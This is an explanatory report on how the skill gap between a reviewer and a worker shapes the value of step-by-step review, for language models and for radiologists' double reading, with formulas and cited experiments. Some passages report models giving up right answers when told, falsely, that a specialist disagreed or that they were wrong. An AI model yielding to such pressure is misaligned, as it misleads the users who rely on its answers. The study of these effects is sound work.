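# How the skill gap between reviewer and worker shapes the value of step-by-step review

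## What step review is and how a skill gap is measured

Step review means checking a piece of work one step at a time instead of judging only its result. Teachers do it when they mark the working in a maths exam. Researchers now study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models write out their reasoning, which a person or another model can check for mistakes. Medicine has an older, related practice called double reading, in which a second clinician interprets the same image or slide as the first. In both fields the checking takes time and money, and its value depends partly on whether the worker or the reviewer is better at the task.

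Here is a model's solution to the problem "compute tan 315°", condensed to three steps from an example that Zhang, Fu and Jin discuss in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026):

1. The angle 315° lies in the fourth quadrant, and its reference angle is 45°.
2. In the fourth quadrant the sine is positive and the cosine is negative.
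3. The tangent is the sine divided by the cosine, so tan 315° = −1.

The answer is right, so a reviewer who only compares it with an answer key will pass it. Reading the steps reveals that the second one swaps the two signs. The swap doesn't change the answer here because a ratio with one negative part is negative whichever part it is. If the question had been sin 315°, the same false belief would have produced the wrong sign.

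When the answer is wrong, reading the steps also shows where the error occurred. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model looks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and arrives at 28. The correct value is 152. The answer key shows only that 28 is wrong, so a reviewer has to read the steps to learn that the first two were sound and the third was not.

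On hard problems, solutions with right answers often contain a wrong step. For ProcessBench, experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics searched 3,400 solutions from twelve 2024 language models for the first error. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school maths problems, and 51.8% did on the hardest olympiad-level set. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave physics questions to three much stronger models and found a wrong step in 24 of 154 right-answer solutions, or 16%. That figure probably overstates the problem, since the argument for the answer failed in only 2 of the 24. The other errors were slips in abandoned or repaired lines of thought, false side remarks, and numerical or algebraic errors that left the answer unchanged.

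Some papers report how often flawed solutions reach the right answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still did. This figure isn't comparable to the ProcessBench percentages, which are not shares of flawed solutions. The corresponding figure for the physics solutions is 24 of 107, or 22%.

### Worker, reviewer and two error rates

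In this report, the worker is the person or model whose work is under review, and the reviewer is the one who checks it. The usual terms are "generator" and "verifier" in papers on language models, and "first reader" and "second reader" in medical papers. Two numbers describe a reviewer. The catch rate is the share of wrong steps or answers that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that the reviewer flags.

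A reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate mean little separately. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the eight reviewers that Yeadon and colleagues tested, had the highest catch rate, flagging 97% of the flawed solutions, but it also flagged 92% of the flawless ones.

Both rates depend on whether they are measured per step or per solution. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of solutions to difficult mathematics problems with a human label on every step, the model Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. Similarly, a reviewer that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions, if its errors are independent.

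Researchers partly choose what counts as a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues include missing justifications along with miscalculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts. Yeadon and colleagues accept plausible claims that lack proof and mark only false ones. Both groups label just the first error, because it is unclear how to judge the steps after it. If a solution has x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows can be valid but use the wrong number. Labelers still disagree. For the physics solutions, one set of labels came from physicists and another from a debate between language models. The two sets agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but where both named a step, they named the same one only 51% of the time. This disagreement adds some noise to any measured catch rate.

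### Three uses of a verdict

One way to act on a reviewer's verdict is filtering, which means discarding rejected work and drawing another sample. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had each worker model answer every problem 64 times, kept the answers that a reviewer model accepted, and measured their accuracy. The verifier gain is that accuracy minus the worker's accuracy without review.

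Correction uses the verdict to change the work itself. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes CodePRM, a system for programming tasks that detects and repairs faulty intermediate steps. (A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution.) Medical double reading is mostly correction too, because the second reader's opinion can change the report.

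The verdict can also serve as a reward for training the worker model. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as giving a reward for each step, and outcome supervision as giving only a total reward for the whole attempt. The experiments in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggested that outcome feedback needs fewer labels to produce right final answers, but that getting the reasoning right takes step feedback or something that approximates it. Checking only final answers misses solutions like the tan 315° case, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) calls these false positives.

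The effect of a reviewer's mistake depends on how the review is used. In filtering, a false alarm usually means drawing one more sample. In correction, it can turn right work into wrong work, and in training, the worker learns from it to avoid something that was fine.

### Measuring the skill of each side

For models, the usual measure of skill is the pass rate. Zhou and colleagues gave every model the same problems, sampled 64 attempts at each, and took the share of attempts that ended in the right answer, averaged over all problems. They did this for the reviewers as well, by asking them to solve the problems themselves. The skill gap is then a subtraction:

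skill gap = reviewer's pass rate − worker's pass rate

If the reviewer solves 70% of the problems and the worker solves 50%, the gap is +20 points. The gap is negative if a weaker model checks a stronger one. It depends on the problem set as much as on the two models, and it can shrink to zero on problems that are easy for both.

This measure has two limits. A pass rate counts right final answers, so it gives full credit to a solution like the one for tan 315°. Also, a process reward model that only outputs a score for each step cannot attempt the problem, so it has no pass rate and the skill gap is undefined.

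Clinicians' skill is harder to measure. The best test is accuracy against a reference diagnosis, which for breast screening means waiting to see who turns out to have cancer. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed about 106,000 Dutch screening examinations for two years. The eight radiologists' individual detection rates ranged from 51.5% to 75.0% of cancers. Months of screening experience had almost no correlation with how many cancers a radiologist detected (0.06), but all eight had at least three years' experience and read more than 6,500 examinations a year, so any effect of experience would be hard to see in this group. Specialisation looks like a better marker of skill. Two of the eight were dedicated breast radiologists, and as second readers they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

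Many medical studies fall back on such markers, including caseload and job title. English breast screening requires each reader to read at least 5,000 examinations a year (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*). In Norway, the median radiologist reads about 3,000 (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*). A study that compares general radiologists with sub-specialists indicates which group is probably more skilled, but not by how much.

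### Doing and judging

The skill gap compares how well the reviewer and the worker do the task, but it doesn't measure how well the reviewer judges work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) distinguishes three abilities: producing a good answer, telling good answers from bad ones, and explaining what is wrong with a bad one.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives the clearest numbers. It had models write proofs for 31 advanced problems and judge 91 proofs of the same problems. Skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the overall judging score, which counts both accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones, but 0.78 with the catch rate, the share of invalid proofs rejected. Strong workers therefore tend to spot errors well as reviewers, but they may also reject too much valid work. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected many valid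 proofs, and some weaker models matched its overall score by being lenient.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find 1/a + 1/b when a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42. It failed, but it correctly approved someone else's flawless solution. The approval could reflect real judgement, since following an argument is often easier than inventing one. But a reviewer that approves nearly everything would also have passed this test, so measuring the catch rate requires flawed work.

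### How double reading works

Double reading dates from the mass chest X-ray surveys for tuberculosis in the late 1940s. Researchers comparing types of film in those surveys found that the readers differed more than the films did, as Geijer and Geijer recount in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (2018). Two readers plus an arbiter is now the European standard for breast screening, while single reading is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

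Programmes differ first in whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion (unblinded reading) or cannot (blinded reading). The word "independent" does not identify which kind is meant, because Duijm and colleagues use it for unblinded reading, while Martiniussen and colleagues use it for two separate interpretations.

The other difference is the rule for disagreements:

- Either reader's alarm counts. If one of the two wants the woman back for more tests, she comes back. This rule finds the most cancers and also keeps every false alarm.
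- Consensus. The two readers discuss the case. In Norway each radiologist scores each breast from 1 to 5, any score of 2 or higher sends the case to discussion, and a third radiologist joins if the two cannot agree.
- Arbitration. A third reader or a group looks at the disagreement and decides. In the English trial that Cooper and colleagues drew on, 13 centres used a third reader and 33 used a group.
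- Pseudo-arbitration. A third reader interprets the case without knowing what the dispute is about, and that opinion serves as the casting vote.

In all of these arrangements, the two readers may be peers. Geijer and Geijer call it over-reading when the second reader is a sub-specialist, and this is the arrangement that deliberately makes the reviewer more skilled than the first reader.

### Two traps in reading the numbers

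The first trap is the word "positive". In most papers on model reviewers it means a correct answer, so a high "true positive rate" describes a reviewer who accepts good work. In medicine it means disease. Not even papers on models agree:

| Source | "Positive" means | Its name for the catch rate | Its name for the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | a correct answer | true negative rate | one minus the true positive rate |
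| Yeadon and colleagues | a solution with an error | sensitivity | one minus specificity |
| Breast-screening studies | cancer | no standard name | no standard name |

The last row leads to the second trap, which is to treat a radiologist's sensitivity as her catch rate when she checks a colleague. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that she calls, but the colleague has already called the easy ones. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) gives the counts for about 99,000 Dutch screening examinations. Of 866 cancers found at screening or within about two years, the first reader had called 616, or 71%. Of the 250 that the first reader missed, the blinded second reader called 82, or 33%. Both readers came from the same team of 13, so a large difference in skill is unlikely to explain the lower rate. In the Norwegian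 counts, similarly, each reader called roughly 70% of all the cancers and roughly 30% of those that the other had scored as normal.

Part of this drop is an artefact, because the 250 misses include 162 cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, and many of those were probably invisible on the original images. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20 to 25% of such cancers were visible in hindsight. By a rough calculation, counting only that fraction raises the first reader's sensitivity to about 83% and the second reader's catch rate on misses to about two thirds, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

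Besides missing cancers, a first reader can also recall patients unnecessarily. Where either reader's decision is enough to recall a patient, the second reader cannot reverse an unnecessary recall.

### What the medical evidence can stand for

Screening programmes record a verdict on the whole case without recording the steps behind it, such as whether the first reader looked in the right place and described the shape correctly before drawing the wrong conclusion. Double reading therefore provides evidence about the skill gap and about rules for combining two opinions, but it cannot show what splitting the work into steps adds.

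A blinded second reader does the task again from scratch, and the programme uses a rule to compare the results, so this isn't review in the ordinary sense either. Unblinded reading and sub-specialist over-reading are closer to a model checking another model's solution, but many studies of them count discrepancies instead of errors. Geijer and Geijer found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22% across 46 studies. Without a later test, such as surgery or biopsy, a discrepancy doesn't show which reader was right.

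Evidence from mathematics may not carry over to medicine. Mathematical reasoning usually comes in clear steps with fairly unambiguous errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) lists as an open question whether step-by-step supervision developed for mathematics will help find errors in medicine, law or biology.

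## When a review raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A review can correct wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Which effect is larger depends on how often the worker was already right, the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and what happens after a flag. Simple algebra shows how these factors combine and why the same reviewer can help one worker and harm another.

### Correction

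Call the worker's accuracy p, the reviewer's catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f. After a flag, the worker repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability d. (If the reviewer does the rewriting, r and d describe the reviewer's changes instead.) A share 1 − p of the answers starts out wrong, and correction rescues a fraction cr of those. A share p starts out right, and correction ruins a fraction fd of those. So

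change in accuracy = (1 − p)cr − pfd

Suppose the reviewer flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the worker then corrects 70% of the flagged wrong answers but makes 80% of the flagged right answers wrong. A worker who is right 60% of the time gives 400 wrong answers in 1,000. The reviewer flags 240 of them, and the worker corrects 168. The reviewer also flags 60 of the 600 right answers, and the worker makes 48 of them wrong. The review therefore adds a net 120 right answers, raising accuracy from 60% to 72%.

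When the same reviewer checks a worker who is right 95% of the time, only 50 of 1,000 answers start out wrong, and the procedure corrects 21 of them. But the reviewer also flags 95 right answers, the worker changes 76 of those to wrong ones, and accuracy falls by 5.5 points.

Gains and losses cancel at the break-even accuracy

p = cr / (cr + fd)

which is 0.84 in this example. Below it correction helps, and above it correction hurts. This is one way a negative skill gap does damage. A reviewer who is weaker than the worker often faces a worker with a high p, which leaves few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. The example is generous to the reviewer, too, because it holds the catch rate fixed while the worker improves, and strong workers' errors are usually harder to catch.

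In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) writes the same condition as a ratio, where cr/fd must exceed p/(1 − p). That threshold is 3 for a worker who is right 75% of the time and 19 for one who is right 95% of the time. In the example, false alarms make 8% of right answers wrong. At 95% accuracy, this lowers the score by 7.6 points, while fixing every error would raise it by only 5.

### Measured gains and losses

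Whether revision raises accuracy depends partly on how accurate the answers were to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models reconsider their own answers without any new information. Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school maths and Llama-3.1-70B on yes/no reading questions both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, while the 70B model did so for only 5%. Yet the 8B model gained 25.5 points of accuracy and the 70B model lost 1.1, because the 8B model had started at 17% accuracy and the 70B model at 89%. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

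Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave three reviewers the same 100 solutions to separate the verdicts from the repairs. The worker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had solved 52 of the 100 olympiad problems. It revised each rejected solution once.

- gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from another developer, caught 27 of the 48 wrong answers and flagged one right answer. The worker repaired 12 and spoilt none.
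- The worker's own model caught 41 of the 48, but it also flagged 18 of the 52 right answers. The worker repaired nine and spoilt three, a gain small enough to be chance.
- Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems, rejected two solutions and changed no final answer.

The reviewer with the highest catch rate therefore wasn't the most useful one. In self-review, the worker kept its right answer after 15 of the 18 false alarms. If it had given up all 18 right answers, its accuracy would have dropped to 43%, and self-review might even have done harm.

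In a related experiment by Reitich, a model answered 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading another model's worked solution. This is closer to a second opinion than to a review, but the results can be counted the same way. The table applies the break-even formula to all three sets of counts.

| Case | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired (cr) | Right answers spoilt (fd) | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
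|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer: gpt-oss-20b reviews | 52% | 25% | 0% | 100% | +12.0 |
| Tanveer: self-review | 52% | 19% | 6% | 76% | +6.0 |
| Zhang: Llama-3.1-8B revises, maths | 17% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Zhang: Llama-3.1-70B revises, reading | 89% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Reitich: Mistral reads Llama 3.2's solution | 35% | 80% | 6% | 93% | +50.6 |
| Reitich: Llama 3.2 reads Mistral's solution | 84% | 40% | 27% | 59% | −16.4 |

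Swapping the two models in the last pair changed both rates and the starting accuracy. A break-even point therefore applies only to the pairing and task it was measured on. The 100% in the first row is based on a single false alarm.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested the equivalent of a reviewer who flags everything. After a model answered a yes/no question, they told it that a specialist assistant had given the opposite answer. Here c and f are both 1, so the verdict carries no information, and accuracy depends on how much more readily the model gives way when it is wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time must be nine times as ready to change a wrong answer as a right one to break even. On 1,989 questions from medicine, science and law, all five models in the main test lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Most of the proprietary models changed wrong answers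 only 1.1 to 2.9 times as readily as right ones, but needed ratios of roughly 5 to 9 to break even. Of four newer models tested on a smaller set of questions, only Claude-Opus-4.8 exceeded its break-even ratio.

Review is more likely to lower accuracy on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions, because changing a wrong answer often produces another wrong answer, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the feedback raises accuracy only if no more than about one answer in five is right to begin with.

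*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) tested 48 pairs of models in which a weaker reviewer rewrote a stronger worker's answers. The review clearly lowered the worker's accuracy in 22 pairs and raised it in 8. Accuracy clearly fell in 10 of the 13 pairs with a skill gap of at least 14 points, and in 12 of the 35 pairs with a smaller gap.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a critic that solved only 40% of the problems from two mathematics contests raised a stronger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%. That is two more problems out of 60, so the result is weak on its own, but it is plausible because the stronger model did the revising and could ignore bad criticism, which keeps d low.

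Accuracy before and after a review isn't enough to work out how many wrong answers the review fixed and how many right ones it spoilt. Reitich re-examined a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 after correcting itself. Only nine answers had been wrong, so GPT-4 must have spoilt between 8 and 17 right ones, but the exact number can't be worked out from the totals. When the researchers used the answer key to keep right answers from being changed, which sets f to zero, the score rose to 195.

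Formatting can distort the comparison too. If a grading program can't read the first answer but can read the second, it records a correction even though the reasoning hasn't changed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes nearly all of the accuracy swing in its self-correction tests to this effect.

### Filtering

Under filtering, a share p(1 − f) of the worker's answers is right and passes the reviewer, and a share (1 − p)(1 − c) is wrong and passes. The accuracy of accepted answers is therefore

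p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Subtracting p gives the verifier gain. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced it as the improvement that a worker approaches by resampling until the reviewer accepts, and their experiments with actual resampling agreed well with it. Some rearranging gives

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(c − f) / share of answers accepted

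Everything here except c − f is positive if the worker is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. So filtering raises accuracy exactly when the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who flags at random has c = f, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

If a worker is right half the time, and a reviewer rejects 10% of right answers (f = 0.1) and catches 68% of wrong ones (c = 0.68), then out of 1,000 answers the reviewer accepts 450 right ones and 160 wrong ones. Accepted answers are 74% accurate, a gain of about 24 points. If a better worker is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), and the reviewer has f = 0.05 and c = 0.17, the reviewer accepts 760 right answers and 166 wrong ones. Accepted answers are then 82% accurate, a gain of about 2 points. Zhou and colleagues measured the two catch rates for one reviewer checking a weak and a strong worker. The other numbers are illustrative.

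The reviewer who lowered the 95% worker's accuracy by 5.5 points through correction would raise it by 2.7 points as a filter. After a false alarm, correction spoils the right answer 80% of the time, whereas a new draw is right 95% of the time. A single redraw, accepted without further review, works like a correction with r = p and d = 1 − p. The correction formula then gives a change of p(1 − p)(c − f), which has no break-even accuracy. As long as c is above f, a weak reviewer whose corrections lower accuracy can therefore be harmless as a filter.

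This safety depends on having another attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a right answer within N attempts, if the system submits nothing when the reviewer rejects them all. With A for the share of answers that the reviewer accepts, it is

accuracy of accepted answers × [1 − (1 − A)^N]

With one attempt, this equals p(1 − f), which is below p if there are any false alarms. In Iyengar's data on software agents that fix reported bugs, filtering a single attempt cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% because the reviewer rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes. Submitting the last attempt when none passes would avoid this loss.

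Filtering also discards work, including some right answers. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the worker needs 1/A draws on average for each accepted answer. In the first example that is 1.6 draws, and 50 of the 390 discarded answers were right. In the second it is only 1.08 draws, but 40 of the 74 discarded answers were right. A reviewer of strong work can therefore raise accuracy slightly even when more than half of the answers it rejects are right.

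### The limits of resampling

More draws raise the chance that the reviewer accepts one of the answers, but they don't make an accepted answer more reliable. According to *Odds Law*, acceptance multiplies the worker's odds (the ratio of right to wrong answers) by (1 − f)/(1 − c), however many draws came before. This factor is 2.8 and 1.14 in the two examples, and it limits how reliable accepted answers can be unless the reviewer catches every error.

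In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) treated a coding benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the reviewer and used a larger hidden set of tests to check which accepted programs worked. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts of their own.

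The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts. The worker gets the easy problems past the reviewer early, so later draws go to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. The formulas above don't predict this rise for independent draws because they treat every problem as equally hard.

Newer data show how much these differences in difficulty matter. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 128 competition problems at an average rate of 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. A redraw will almost never fix those, whatever the reviewer's catch rate. With thousands of attempts, at least one answer is right for 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer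 still gets only about 43% right.

In general, extra review votes raise the ceiling only if they reduce the acceptance of wrong answers relative to the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar compared one judgement by a language model with the majority of nine. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than the single judgement and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of attempts. On mathematics problems, it made almost no difference. A third of the wrong answers there were each accepted by at least six of the eight judge models, and a majority vote makes such an answer more likely to pass.

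### False alarms over many steps

If a reviewer wrongly flags each correct step with probability f, independently of the other steps, a correct solution with n steps passes with probability (1 − f)^n. With 20 steps and a 2% false-alarm rate per step, this is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so the reviewer flags a third of correct solutions. To flag only 10% of them, the reviewer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. Real false alarms probably cluster, since a reviewer who misreads a problem may object to several steps of one solution, so fewer correct solutions would be flagged at the same per-step rate.

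Accumulated false alarms reduce the benefit of correction. In the first worked example, raising the false-alarm rate per solution from 10% to 33%, with everything else unchanged, lowers the break-even accuracy from 84% to 61%. Long solutions also raise the catch rate, because a reviewer who misses the real error may flag a sound step in the same solution. But that flag sends the worker to the wrong step, so a repair is less likely.

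Filtering is less affected by false alarms. Suppose a flawed solution of n steps has one wrong step, which the reviewer catches with probability c, and the reviewer wrongly flags each correct step with probability f. The flawed solution gets through with probability (1 − c)(1 − f)^(n − 1), and a correct one with probability (1 − f)^n. The correct solution is therefore (1 − f)/(1 − c) times as likely to get through, whatever the number of steps. False alarms remove right and wrong solutions in nearly equal proportion, so accepted solutions are no less reliable when they are long. But filtering requires more draws, about 50% more for 20-step solutions when f is 2%.

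A search that never returns to a rejected branch loses this protection. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) proves that false alarms compound along the path to a solution, so the tolerable false-alarm rate per check is inversely proportional to the number of checks. Missed errors add only limited extra searching, because the program eventually hits a dead end and turns back.

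### The cost of review and the stakes of an error

A review costs time or money on every item but changes only some of them. It is worth doing when the gain in accuracy, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the review. If the gain is 12 points, an error has to cost more than about 8 times as much as a review, and if the gain is 2 points, more than 50 times as much. Filtering adds the cost of discarded attempts, so the average cost of an accepted answer is the combined cost of one attempt and one review, divided by the share of attempts accepted.

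In Tanveer's experiment, solving a problem without review took an average of 668 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Review by gpt-oss-20b raised the average to 3,511, which works out to about 24,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. The weakest reviewer doubled the token count without raising accuracy.

A reviewer that is stronger than the worker could do the task itself. Zhang and Shrestha found that review by Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B working alone scored another 6.4 points higher. Across all 48 pairs, having the stronger model review the weaker one took 2.8 times as much computing as asking the stronger model directly, and the answers were 3 points less accurate. A large gain over the worker is therefore a poor reason to use review unless the stronger model is unavailable to do the task itself.

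The break-even formula gives equal weight to spoiling a right answer and repairing a wrong one. Zhang's paper includes a formula that weights harm separately, though its experiments use only equal weights. If each spoilt answer has weight λ, the break-even accuracy becomes cr/(cr + λfd). For software that people already rely on, spoiling a right answer might be three times as bad as leaving a wrong one. With that weight, the break-even accuracy in the worked example drops from 84% to 64%.

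High stakes also change the case for filtering, because a system can decline to answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave a right program a value of 1, a wrong one a penalty, and no program a value of 0. With a penalty of 4, submitting is worthwhile only if more than 80% of accepted answers are right. The filter that gained 2 points meets that threshold at 82%, but the one that gained 24 points reaches only 74%. At this penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even with free computing, and a large enough penalty reduces it to zero.

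## How error detection changes with the skill of each side

The formulas for correction and filtering take the catch rate and the false-alarm rate as given, but in practice both depend on the worker, the reviewer and the difficulty of the problem. To separate these influences, Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 language models review solutions from all 15, including its own, for a total of 225 pairings.

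Fourteen of the fifteen models have open weights and between 2 and 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). They come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The fifteenth is GPT-4o. The models worked on 2,347 mathematics problems (grade-school to olympiad level), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 language-reasoning problems (including logic exercises, short passages and graduate-level science questions). Every problem has one known answer, which the reviewers didn't see. A reviewer read the problem and one worked solution, wrote an explanation, and gave a single verdict on the whole solution. The main experiment therefore tests the review of written-out reasoning in general, not verdicts on separate steps.

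Reviewers judged eight of each worker's 64 attempts at a problem, four right and four wrong when the worker had produced enough of each. The average pass rate of all 15 models on a problem measures its difficulty, so a problem with a 20% pass rate is hard and one with a 90% pass rate is easy.

A solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct, even if some of its steps were wrong. Correct answers to hard problems often come with a wrong step, so some of the objections counted as false alarms on those problems were probably justified.

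### Stronger workers make errors that are harder to catch

Strong workers mostly fail on hard problems, so comparing catch rates directly would confuse the effect of the worker's skill with that of the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured catch rates only on problems that every worker had got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong solution per worker for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

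In mathematics, the reviewer Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the reviewers showed the same decline in all three subjects. They also wrongly rejected a slightly smaller share of correct solutions as workers got stronger. Most reviewers accepted more than 70% of correct solutions from every worker, and nearly all of those from the strongest workers.

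One pair of solutions suggests why. The problem asks for the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random get an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which gives 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that a 2 with an odd prime gives an odd sum, but then added the probability of that case to the others and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2, but its later steps were consistent with that error, and it arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B approved this solution, though it had solved the problem correctly when reviewing Llama-3.1-8B's solution.

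The proposed explanation is that weak workers contradict themselves, while strong workers make one early mistake and then reason soundly from it. To test this on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search 98,782 wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and a missing final answer. These errors became rarer as the workers became stronger. This fits the explanation, but the search did not test whether reviewers catch surface errors more often than other errors, which the explanation also assumes.

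The reviewer and the stronger worker are both Qwen models, which may also contribute to the fall from 68% to 17%. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models reviewed their own and each other's wrong answers about medical images. Each was more likely to accept its own errors than other models', even after adjusting for how deceptive each worker's errors were. But a shared model family can't be the only cause, since reviewers from the other families also caught fewer errors from strong workers.

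### Which workers gain most from a review

Filtering helps most when there are many errors to remove and the reviewer can recognise them. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter every worker's solutions to 181 mathematics problems with solve rates of 70–80%. The gain from filtering was largest for weak to medium workers. The strongest workers made few errors, and GPT-4o caught a smaller share of them.

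Review can therefore bring a weaker worker close to a stronger one. Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B on these problems, and GPT-4o's filtering of both reduced the gap by about three quarters, to 2.5 points. Across all the problems in a subject, review closed less of the gap between weaker and stronger workers, mostly 30–50%.

The best choice of worker also depends on how hard the problems are. With Qwen3-32B as the reviewer, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 was the most efficient of three sizes on easy problems, because after filtering it performed nearly as well as the larger ones with much less computation. The 9-billion version was the best choice on medium problems, and the largest model remained clearly better on hard ones.

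A strong model can sometimes be cheaper as a reviewer than as a worker. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o alone got 95.2% right, and the small model Qwen3-4B got 95.4% right with GPT-4o filtering its answers. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens per problem as a reviewer and 482 as a worker. Qwen3-4B used another 551 tokens per problem, so the saving depends on those tokens being cheap. Qwen3-4B also scored 93.8% without any review, so the reviewer had few errors to catch. In Zhang and Shrestha's experiment, review cost more than asking the stronger model directly, but the reviewers had to rewrite the answers as well as judge them.

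### Why hard problems produce false alarms

A problem's difficulty mainly affects whether reviewers accept right answers. In Zhou and colleagues' data, reviewers accepted right solutions more often as problems got easier, while the catch rate showed no consistent trend. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verdicts, reports a false-alarm rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

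Reviewers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so their own mistakes lead them to reject correct work. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The contents match only if he picks one of those two, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model acting as the reviewer, counted only one particular ball as a match, gave the answer as 1/5, and rejected the solution.

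Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 of GPT-4o's reviews of correct solutions at each difficulty level to measure how common this is. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms came with a mistake in the reviewer's own full or partial solution. Some of the others may be misreadings of the worker's argument, and some may be fair objections to flawed solutions that reached the correct answer.

A simple model shows how a reviewer's skill turns into the two error rates when all it does is solve and compare. Suppose a question has k options, the reviewer solves it with probability q, and its wrong answers fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong options. It rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong, so f = 1 − q. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has picked the same one, so c = 1 − (1 − q)/(k − 1). Subtracting gives

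c − f = (kq − 1)/(k − 1)

This is positive only when q is greater than 1/k, so such a reviewer improves filtered answers only if it solves the question more often than a guesser would. If the question has three options and the reviewer always gets it wrong, it rejects every right answer and only half of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues use this extreme case to explain why reviewers did worse than chance on the hardest language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

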